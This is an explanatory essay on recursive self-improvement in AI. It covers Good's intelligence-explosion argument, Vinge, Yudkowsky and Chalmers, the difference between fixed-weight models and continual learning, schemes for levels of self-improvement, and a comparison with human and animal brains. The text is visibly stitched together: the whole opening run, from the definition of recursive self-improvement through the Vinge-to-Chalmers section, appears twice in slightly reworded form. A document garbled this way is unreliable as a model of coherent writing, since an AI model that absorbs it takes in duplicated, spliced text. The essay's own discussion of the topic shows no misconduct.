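# Self-Improving AI and Human Intelligence: Fixed Models, Recursive Improvement and the Singularity

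## What is recursive self-improvement, and why might it cause an intelligence explosion?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system makes itself, or its successor, better at making further improvements. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and for most of that time it interested mainly a few statisticians, science-fiction writers and philosophers. AI companies now work on it openly. In August 2026 Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* that OpenAI had a researcher leading work on RSI and that a start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI.

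A popular argument that self-improving AI would lead to a singularity combines several claims, each of which could fail separately. It holds that a useful AI must keep raising its own intelligence, that animals, including people, cannot raise theirs, and that such an AI would therefore overtake them all and bring about a singularity. But an AI might be useful without improving itself. It might improve itself for a while and then stall, above or below the human level. It might also far surpass people and still leave a world whose course they could roughly foresee.

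### How a model is made and used

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which is a long calculation whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict each next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved those predictions. After weeks or months of this on thousands of chips, the network can continue almost any text and has learned grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning.

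Post-training makes the network usable. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, then has it attempt tasks and adjusts the weights to favour whatever led to high scores. The scores come from people, other models, or automatic checks such as software tests.

Then the developer stops changing the weights and releases the model. Engineers call running the finished model "inference", and the weights normally stay the same during it. The model can still solve new problems. It can also use something a person told it ten minutes earlier, because that text is part of its input. The text doesn't change the network. Such a model has a fixed capability, but people can get more out of it with a better scaffold, the ordinary program that developers usually put around a model to supply tools, a memory and a procedure for working through long tasks.

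An AI system could therefore improve several parts of itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, sort existing attempts by whether the system changes the model's instructions, its stored memories and skills, its weights, or the scaffold's code. A less direct route is for the AI to help its developer do the research for the next model, which is a new network with new weights. The "self" that improves is then a line of models, none of which edits itself. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), counts both routes as RSI, including cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

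Zhang and colleagues also require the system to improve its capacity to improve. Suppose a model rewrites its own instructions and gets better at arithmetic. This is self-improvement, but it is recursive only if the new instructions also make the model better at rewriting instructions. Otherwise, the model starts the next round with the same rewriting skill as in the last, and the gains don't build on each other.

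### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the classic reason to expect such a process to run away. Turing had already suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and Good first described the mechanism in 1959, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The version everyone quotes is from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper largely about how brains work and how a machine might copy them. The argument takes up a few lines, and with its gap filled in it looks like this:

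1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. (Unstated.) Each improvement makes the next one at least as easy to find.
5. Conclusion: there would be an "intelligence explosion", and it would leave human intelligence far behind.

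Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People who quote him often leave out that condition. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers explains why the machine should be able to improve on itself and not only on human work. People designed the machine, and it is a better designer than they are. It can therefore design something better than anything they could design, which means something better than itself. By the same reasoning, its successor can do the same. Ord notes that this repetition is only implicit in Good's text.

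Repeated improvement alone does not produce an explosion, though, because the gains can shrink. Each generation is better at design than the last, but the remaining improvements may be harder to make because earlier designers made the easy ones. Good's conclusion follows only if design ability keeps up with this difficulty. In Chalmers's example of how this could fail, a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good expected, but the compounded gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

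Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, disagree because ideas may become harder to find, or the loop may run short of something that better AI does not supply, such as computing power. They express Good's unstated premise in measurable terms, roughly that a one percent advance in the technology raises the pace of further advances by more than one percent. This could hold for some years and then fail, which would produce a spurt of progress, possibly a very large one.

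### From Vinge to Chalmers

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the word "singularity" for the runaway improvement Good described. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) also compares people with animals, as the popular version of the argument does. Vinge wrote that animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, while people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such trials at much higher speeds would bring a future as different from the human past as people are from other animals. His comparison concerns how quickly minds find solutions and treats people as fast, whereas the popular version claims that all brains are fixed. He also listed computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement of the human brain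 as possible routes to the singularity. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) described a machine that might start an intelligence explosion. He called it a "seed AI" and defined it as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". Cunningham and colleagues credit him with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" and think it plausible that he coined it. Yudkowsky's default scenario was a single seed AI that improves itself to superintelligence very rapidly, and he wanted designers to prepare for this to take weeks or hours.

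Yudkowsky had in mind a program that understands its own code and edits it, and present-day language models fit that description badly. Their abilities lie in billions of weights, which neither engineers nor the models can yet read and revise as a programmer revises code. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the experiments on how well models can inspect themselves and found no evidence of the complete self-access that their theory of self-improvement requires. To make a model substantially better, a developer normally trains it further or trains a successor, which takes chips, electricity and time. Any self-improvement loop therefore includes a research laboratory, and its speed depends partly on how fast the laboratory can run experiments.

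Chalmers restated the argument as separate premises so that critics could challenge each one. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of interest in continuing, or deliberate prevention. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades.

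The step from AI to AI+ depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. The usual way to produce a human-level intelligence is to have a child, and that method is not extendible because getting better at conceiving children does not make them more intelligent. A learning algorithm probably is extendible, because engineers can refine it and run it for longer. I think this is an important correction to the popular claim, because it bases the contrast with animals on how new minds are made rather than on what a single mind can do in its lifetime.

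## What is recursive self-improvement, and why might it cause an intelligence explosion?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system makes itself, or its successor, better at making further improvements. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and for most of that time it interested mainly a few statisticians, science-fiction writers and philosophers. AI companies now work on it openly. In August 2026, Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* that OpenAI had a researcher leading work on RSI, and that a start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI.

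A popular argument for the singularity combines several claims, each of which can fail separately. It says that a useful AI must keep raising its own intelligence, that such an AI would overtake every animal, including people, because animals cannot raise theirs, and that the result would be a singularity. But an AI might be useful without improving itself. It might improve itself for a while and then stall, above or below the human level. Even if it far surpassed people, they might still be able to roughly predict the future.

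### How a language model works

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, a very long calculation whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict each next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. After weeks or months of this on thousands of chips, the network can continue almost any text and has learned grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning.

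Post-training makes the network usable. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, then has it attempt tasks and adjusts the weights to favour whatever led to high scores. The scores come from people, other models, or automatic checks such as software tests.

After training, the developer stops changing the weights and releases the model. Running the finished model is called inference, and the weights normally stay the same during it. The model can still solve a new problem, or use something a person told it ten minutes earlier, because that text is part of its input, but the text doesn't change the weights. Such a model has a fixed capability. However, developers usually surround it with a scaffold, an ordinary program that supplies tools, a memory and a procedure for working through long tasks, and a better scaffold gets more work out of the same weights.

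An AI system could therefore improve several parts of itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, sort existing attempts by what the system changes: the model's instructions, its store of memories and skills, its weights, or the scaffold's code. Less directly, an AI can help its developer do the research for the next model, which is a new network with new weights. The "self" that improves is then a line of models, since no model edits itself. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, counts both routes as RSI, including cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

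For Zhang and colleagues, self-improvement is recursive only if the system also improves its ability to improve. A model that rewrites its own instructions and gets better at arithmetic has improved itself. But if the new instructions don't make it better at rewriting instructions, it starts the next round with the same rewriting skill as before, and the gains don't compound.

### Good's argument

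The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the classic reason to expect such a process to run away. Turing had already suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and Good first described the mechanism in 1959, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The version everyone quotes is from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper largely about how brains work and how a machine might copy them. In full, with a premise that Good left unstated, the argument looks like this:

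1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. (Unstated.) Each improvement makes the next one at least as easy to find.
5. Conclusion: there would be an "intelligence explosion", and it would leave human intelligence far behind.

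Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out this condition when they quote him. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explains why the machine should be able to improve on itself and not merely on human work. People designed the machine, but it is a better designer than they are, so it can design something better than anything they could, and therefore better than itself. By the same reasoning, its successor can do the same. Ord notes that Good's text only implies this repetition.

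Repeated self-improvement does not by itself cause an explosion, because the steps can shrink. Each generation is a better designer than the last, but the remaining improvements may be harder to find because earlier designers took the easy ones. Good's conclusion follows only if the designers' gains keep up with the growing difficulty. In a counterexample from Chalmers, a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even if this continued forever, with every machine designing a better one as Good expected, the total gain would be only about 21 percent.

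Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, disagree because ideas may become harder to find, or the loop may run short of something that better AI does not supply, such as computing power. They turn the unstated premise into a measurable test, which is roughly whether a one percent advance in the technology raises the pace of further advances by more than one percent. The premise could hold for some years and then fail, which would produce a spurt of progress, possibly a very large one.

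### From Vinge to Chalmers

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to Good's intelligence explosion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) also made the comparison with animals that the popular version relies on. He wrote that animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds would be as far from the human past as people are from other animals. This comparison concerns how quickly a mind finds solutions and counts people as fast, which is different from saying that all brains are stuck. Vinge also listed routes to the singularity other than AI, including computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement of the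 human intellect. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the non-profit Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), described the kind of machine that might start the process. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) calls it a "seed AI", an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". Cunningham and colleagues credit him with popularising the last phrase and think he plausibly coined it. His default scenario was that a single seed AI would improve itself to superintelligence very rapidly, and he wanted designers to prepare for this to happen within weeks or hours.

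Present-day language models are quite unlike the program Yudkowsky had in mind, which would understand and edit its own code. Their abilities lie in billions of weights, which neither engineers nor the models can yet read and revise the way a programmer revises a program. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the experiments on how well models can inspect themselves and found no evidence of the complete self-access that their theory of self-improvement requires. To make a model substantially better, a developer normally trains it further or trains a successor, which takes chips, electricity and time. Any self-improvement loop therefore runs through a research laboratory, and its speed depends partly on how fast the laboratory can run experiments.

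Chalmers restated the argument as separate premises so that critics could attack each one. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He qualifies each with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of interest in continuing, or deliberate prevention. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

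Chalmers argues that the step from AI to AI+ requires an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. The standard way to produce a human-level intelligence is to have a child, and that method is not obviously extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. A learning algorithm probably is extendible, because engineers can refine it and run it for longer. This makes the contrast with animals stronger than in the popular version, because it depends only on how new minds are produced and not on what a single mind can do in its lifetime.

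Chalmers's step from AI+ to AI++ depends on a premise missing from Good's argument. He calls it the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis fails if intelligence has an upper limit, if returns diminish, or if intelligence can increase without improving design ability. Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It works for any ability that helps in building systems with even more of that ability, and he gives programming as an example. Other abilities would improve only to the extent that they correlate with that one, so a machine might gain enormously in calculation but very little in wisdom.

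### Loops, automation, acceleration and explosion

People who argue about recursive self-improvement (RSI) often mean different things by it. Some writers apply the phrase to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include nearly every technology so far, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, largely avoid the phrase because of this ambiguity.

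A system has a feedback loop when its output later becomes one of its inputs. Chipmaking has one because engineers use computers to design computer chips, and AI has had them for a long time. We can't infer how strong a loop is from the fact that it exists.

Full automation of AI research means that AI systems do all the work that human researchers now do. Laboratories might keep employing people even after AI could match them at the same cost, because of regulation or slow adoption. Progress could slow even in a fully automated laboratory if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the AI systems' research ability.

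In self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress keeps speeding up without additional people, chips or other outside inputs. This does not require full automation, since a laboratory with a constant human staff could in principle accelerate this way. It is hard to detect from outside because AI companies have been adding chips rapidly, so faster gains in capabilities may be due as much to spending as to self-improvement.

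Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Most writers use the term more loosely, for any period in which AI-driven AI research makes capabilities grow faster and faster, regardless of what eventually ends the acceleration. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the hypothesis, describes an explosion as rapidly accelerating growth that quickly makes artificial agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which 23 of 25 experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Most of them presumably meant the term in the looser sense.

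In its historical sense, "singularity" means a change past which prediction fails, which Vinge described as a point "where our models must be discarded". In its mathematical sense, it means a finite date at which a growth model reaches infinity, though Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the real quantity to become infinite. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", he can only have meant something closer to the historical sense. Axios noted the following month that people were still choosing the research goals, checking the results and overseeing the computing for training.

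## Does an AI have to keep improving itself to be useful?

An AI can be useful without continually raising its own intelligence. The popular argument for the singularity starts from the opposite claim, which is false if taken literally. In a February research note, S&P Global (2026) explains that most AI products do not update the model's weights while they run, contrary to a common belief that they learn on the job. People still pay for these products. But a more careful version of the claim deserves an answer, because a worker who could never learn anything would be a poor colleague.

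### The case for learning on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes asking language models to tidy up transcripts, pick clips to publish and help write essays. He rated the results of these short, text-only tasks about five out of ten, but it bothered him more that the results did not improve. A person who starts at that level improves as an editor corrects them, whereas with a model he could only keep rewording the instructions.

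Companies have the same problem. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes how a team patches the instructions after a mistake and closes the ticket, but the same kind of mistake eventually comes back. The system is often no better on day 500 than on day one.

Laws, prices and software also change after training ends, and each workplace has facts that no training text contains, such as which supplier always delivers late. Documents and instructions can supply many of these facts. CSDN's *Why We Need Continual Learning*, an essay reposted on a Chinese site for developers, accepts that text is enough when the answer, or its pieces, already exists somewhere. But it reports a growing view that text is not enough for genuine discovery, such as new mathematics, for fields with an adversary, such as computer security, or for know-how that people find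 hard to put into words.

This is at most a reason for an AI to keep learning, which is different from becoming more intelligent. An accountant who studies the new tax rules becomes more useful without becoming more intelligent. The AI also doesn't have to update itself, since its developer can train a new version every few months.

Software security is a good test of how useful fixed models can be. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* expects major changes in the world even if model capabilities freeze at today's level. Its example is Project Glasswing, which used the model Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. In the first weeks the model found more than ten thousand serious ones, and patching them became the slow part. Anthropic sells the model, and Epoch AI, a research institute, concluded in June 2026 that its practical advantage over other models in finding flaws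 was unclear. But those models also have fixed weights, so this doubt isn't about whether fixed models can be useful.

*dwarkesh patel on continual learning*, a reply to Patel on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument about ordinary work. Even if models stayed at roughly their current level and never learned on the job, people would build around what the models can do, and the effect would still be transformational.

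Fixed weights also make a model easier to check. When a government institute tests a fixed model for dangerous capabilities, it is testing the same model that people will use, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains. The results hold until the developer releases an update, which the institute can then test. Hospitals and banks have a similar reason to want a model that behaves the same way from one day to the next.

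### What can change while the weights stay the same

The context window is the text a model can take into account at once: its instructions, the conversation, and any documents or results the scaffold adds. In an example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers, and in about two hours it found the cause, an obscure debugging setting, by testing one configuration at a time. Claude had to learn the facts of this failure as it investigated, which engineers call in-context learning. This kind of learning can supply much of what a model needs to know about a particular job.

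The model loses what it learned from the text in its context window when the session ends. A long session can go wrong before then, because the window fills up with the model's own failed attempts. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an article on a personal website, describes the programmer Geoffrey Huntley's remedy, a scaffold that starts every round in a new session and passes on only two files, which hold the plan and the lessons so far.

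Notes like these can last indefinitely. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the memory of current AI products as a database separate from the frozen weights. The scaffold has to find the right note and put it back in the context window, where it takes space from everything else. Notes are also limited to what someone can write down. A page about how an editor likes her articles conveys less than a year of working with her would.

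Tools give a model information that neither its weights nor its notes contain. A search engine supplies today's news, and a program that runs code shows whether the code works. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that use tools to improve their answers. Among them, CRITIC checks a draft with search and other tools, and Self-Debugging uses the errors a program produces to repair it. This works best when a tool can clearly show whether an answer is right, which no tool can do for a question like whether a joke will offend a client.

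A model can also spend longer on a question, trying several approaches and checking its own answer. The user pays for the extra computing every time, and it doesn't help with the next question. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which the gains from repeated self-revision levelled off after a few rounds, and others in which models without outside feedback failed to correct their reasoning and often made it worse.

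A better scaffold helps with every task it handles. The article *Recursive Self-Improvement* gives two examples from Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Cline, which makes a coding agent, raised the score of Claude Opus 4.5 from 47 to 57 percent by hand. A few months later, an AI agent applied the same method for 17 hours, for about $50, and raised the number of tasks another model, Kimi K3, completed from 69 to 79 out of 89. Its changes included better retries and a way to detect when the model was stuck in a loop. The forum post *recursive self improvement is three different things* describes this kind of progress as improvement "of systems, not of minds".

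Much of the gain seems to come from using more of the ability the model already has, which limits how large the gain can be. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) supports this reading. A simulated robot agent with a frozen model rewrote the text the model reads, and in five separate runs the new text let it pass 18 to 42 more of 99 test episodes it had not practised on. But the agent was allowed only a fixed number of requests, and it learned to make fewer of them, which made the new text specific to the system using it.

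### Continual learning and catastrophic forgetting

Continual learning means updating a model's weights after release as it gains experience, without losing what it already knew. Some writers, including Gradient Flow, also count lasting changes to notes and instructions. A skill stored in the weights takes up no room in the context window and doesn't have to be put into words.

Engineers can train a finished model further, but keeping its other skills intact is difficult. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. They trained a small network on sums that add one and then on sums that add two. As it learned the second set, it lost the ability to do the first.

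Learning a new skill can damage an old one because a network's skills share the same weights, and training on new examples corrects only the errors on those examples. For example, a toy network might have two weights, a and b. It multiplies its first input by a and its second by b, then adds the results. Its first skill is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, which it does with a = 1 and b = 1. The developer then trains it only on a second skill, which is to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training raises a to 3 but doesn't change b, because b is multiplied by 0 and so doesn't affect the error. The network now has the second skill, but it answers 4 when both inputs are 1. Setting a = 3 and b = −1 would give it both skills, but training on the second skill alone doesn't change b to −1.

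The obvious remedy is to mix old examples into the new training data, which would lead the toy network to the right weights. For a large model this is expensive, and the developer needs examples of everything worth keeping. Other methods penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old skills, or freeze the original weights and train a small add-on. The more these methods protect the old weights, the less freely the model can learn.

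In February, Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for businesses, reviewed the more interesting ideas and concluded that none avoids the trade-off. It thinks the problem is pushing companies towards narrow models that each do one job, so forgetting everything else matters little. Baseten also serves that market. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* is more hopeful, and argues from recent research that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume, if the techniques work at larger scale. Writing in 2025, Patel did not expect a solution within a few years. According to Transformer, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed with him that the missing ability was a major bottleneck.

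Retraining in rounds is a more cautious approach. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service model that learns from its own past work this way. Its weights stay fixed while each version serves customers, and a person approves each new version before it goes into service. If the business changes its refund policy, the model has to follow the new text it receives until the next round.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, November 2026) reports a more radical experiment, in which a model with 27 billion weights diagnosed its own failures and edited the weights behind them, without conventional training. One edit made it 6.6 points more accurate on unseen problems, and its accuracy kept rising over eight sessions in a row. A harder test for continual learning is whether a model keeps all its other skills after hundreds of such edits.

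### Passing human experts

The essay on CSDN gave new mathematics as a case where fixed weights might not be enough. AI produced a great deal of new mathematics in 2026. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, but withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him on guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, works in rounds of generating,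 verifying and revising a solution, as S&P Global noted in March.

These accounts mention prompts, guidance and checking, but no change to the models' weights during the work. The weights could still have changed, because an AI system can train in the middle of a task. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had done this at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, practising on variations of the contest problems until it could solve the originals. Unless something similar happened in 2026, models with fixed weights solved problems that generations of specialists had failed to solve.

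The models had already improved a lot before that. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to post-training on problems with automatically checkable answers. This is self-improvement in the broad sense, because the model trains on its own attempts, but the developer sets up the training and decides when it ends. Some machines have surpassed human experts without this kind of training. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 using rules for judging positions that IBM engineers had written and tuned.

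### A ladder of improvement

Between a fixed model and a self-improving one there are several intermediate cases, which differ in what changes and in whether the change lasts.

1. A fixed model. A program puts every incoming email through the same model, with the same instructions and the same steps. Nothing that happens with one email affects the next.
2. A model that adapts within a task. GenArtist, an agent that makes images, inspects each picture it generates and adds a correction to its plan if an object is missing. The weights do not change.
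3. A model that keeps learning. The customer-service model in *CARE* gets new weights after each round of experience.
4. A system that improves at a task. The simulated robot agent kept its rewritten text and did better on new episodes, although its model stayed frozen.
5. A system that improves at improving. The same robot project also tried changing the way the agent revises its text. It kept one such change, but repeated runs did not clearly show that the change helped.

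A system can reach the fourth rung without the third, as the robot did. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends testing any system said to have reached the fourth rung on tasks other than the one it practised, because it may only have found a good solution to a single problem.

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Vision in the Era of Agents*, define the step from the fourth rung to the fifth precisely. They call the procedure that turns experience into changes the updater, U. On the fourth rung, each round follows the rule

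new agent = U(old agent, experience)

with the same U every time. On the fifth, experience also changes U, and a later round has to use the part that changed. An example would be a system that retrains the evaluator that scores its trial runs, and then uses the new scores to guide its next update. By this standard, several methods that their inventors describe as RSI belong on the fourth rung, because their updater never changes. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes the same loose usage among people who build software agents, who now apply the term to loops that improve prompts, tools or memory around a frozen model.

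Thirty-five Chinese researchers published a scheme in September 2026 with five levels based on who makes the decisions. The Rundown AI summarises it in *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). At Level 1 the AI carries out upgrades that people designed, and at Level 2 it diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At Level 3 it controls what it learns next, and at Level 4 it controls how it adapts after release. At Level 5 it can redesign the improvement process itself. The first two rungs of the ladder above have no clear place in this scheme, because AI on those rungs doesn't improve in any lasting way. A model that keeps learning could be at any of the first four levels, depending on how much its developer decides for it.

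The researchers placed 75.4 percent of 491 papers at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9 percent, about 29 papers, at Level 5. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026) places most current work slightly higher, at Levels 2 and 3, and names catastrophic forgetting and the difficulty of automating research judgement as obstacles to Level 5. Readers can infer little about results from a Level 5 label, and people may still set the goals, protect the tests and veto releases at that level. Zhang and colleagues apply a stricter standard, that the system must have become better at improving, and find that no deployed system has convincingly met it.

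Liu and colleagues separate what improves from who drives the improvement, two questions that a single ladder combines. The thing that improves can be an answer, the model, the scaffold, the environment in which the system practises, or the "improver" that produces the changes. The feedback that drives improvement can come from people, from the results of the system's actions or from other AI models, and the way of producing feedback can itself develop with experience. What improves and who drives it vary independently, so a system could have fully automatic feedback without ever changing its improver. A system reaches RSI, the last of their seven milestones, only if its improver changes.

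### A model and a line of models

Under all these schemes, an AI that never changes can still take part in recursive self-improvement. Suppose a laboratory uses model A to write the training code and choose the data for model B. B turns out to be better than A at this work, and helps to build an even better model, C. Each new model is better at building models than the one before, even though its own weights stay the same from release to retirement. Machine tools improved in a similar way. No lathe became more precise by itself, but engineers used each generation of lathes to make parts for more precise ones.

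Many people now use the term RSI to mean this. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its successor without human help, while the programmer Simon Willison (2026) also uses it for AI systems that only help to train their successors.

A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls this the easy kind. In the hard kind, an AI changes its own design while keeping all its memories and goals, which the post suggests may be impossible with neural networks. Recent experiments fall between the two. Monitor's *Umetna inteligenca popravlja sama sebe* (2026) describes one in which MIT researchers had GPT-6 Astra improve a much smaller model by editing that model's weights, while Astra itself stayed the same.

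Salvaggio reasonably asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to if no model in the line changes. Any loop needs a signal that separates good changes from bad ones, and he argues that each automatic signal replaces human judgement only on a particular task. He thinks today's models cannot produce equally good signals for every layer of their own workings. Agents with the same training also tend to converge on the same tasks, and he compares a closed loop of them to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents tackled the research questions of unpublished papers and the human researchers graded their work. The agents could do the engineering, but they did not abandon an approach when it had obviously failed.

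One reply is that the "self" in self-improvement is the whole research operation. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models recursive self-improvement this way and finds that the loop can be nearly closed while people still do much of the work, as long as they can evaluate and use the AI's contributions efficiently. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a growing role for AI in research does not by itself show that each improvement is helping to produce the next.

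This settles what the word refers to, but Salvaggio's point about signals still holds. *CARE* offers some support for it. Its developers used an outside AI model to diagnose failures because they expected a model that diagnosed itself to reinforce its own errors. A laboratory has many such outside checks, including its staff, its users and the results of its experiments. His objection is therefore much more serious for a single model that tries to improve alone than for a line of models.

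## Are animal and human minds fixed in capacity?

The popular argument for the singularity relies on the claim that animals, including people, cannot raise their own intelligence. This is roughly true of an adult's basic mental capacity, but human ability has grown greatly, both within lifetimes and across generations.

### Learning and capacity

In 1980 the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and William Chase published an experiment in which a student, Steve Faloon, listened to random digits and repeated them back. He started with an ordinary span of about seven digits, and after more than 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to hear groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. When the experimenters switched from digits to letters, his span fell to about six letters.

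The student had learned a remarkable skill without increasing his capacity. Capacity means how much a mind can hold at once, how fast it works, and how well it solves new kinds of problems, an ability psychologists call fluid intelligence. Learning adds knowledge and skill, which can let a mind do much more with the same capacity.

Learning physically changes the brain by strengthening and weakening the connections between nerve cells, which play roughly the same role as weights in a neural network. Even a mouse therefore learns continually, which most released language models do not. The number, speed and general layout of the cells in an adult brain change far less.

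### How big and how fast a brain can be

Elephants and whales have larger brains than people, so size alone is a poor measure of mental capacity. Researchers get a more plausible ranking by counting neurons, the cells that carry the brain's signals, in the cerebral cortex. This folded outer layer of the brain is involved in planning and language. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) broke down an African elephant's brain into a liquid and counted the cell nuclei in small samples. The elephant's brain had three times as many neurons as a human brain, but 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps control movement. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* and found a similar pattern.

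| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | 0.5 kg | 33 billion | 8 billion |

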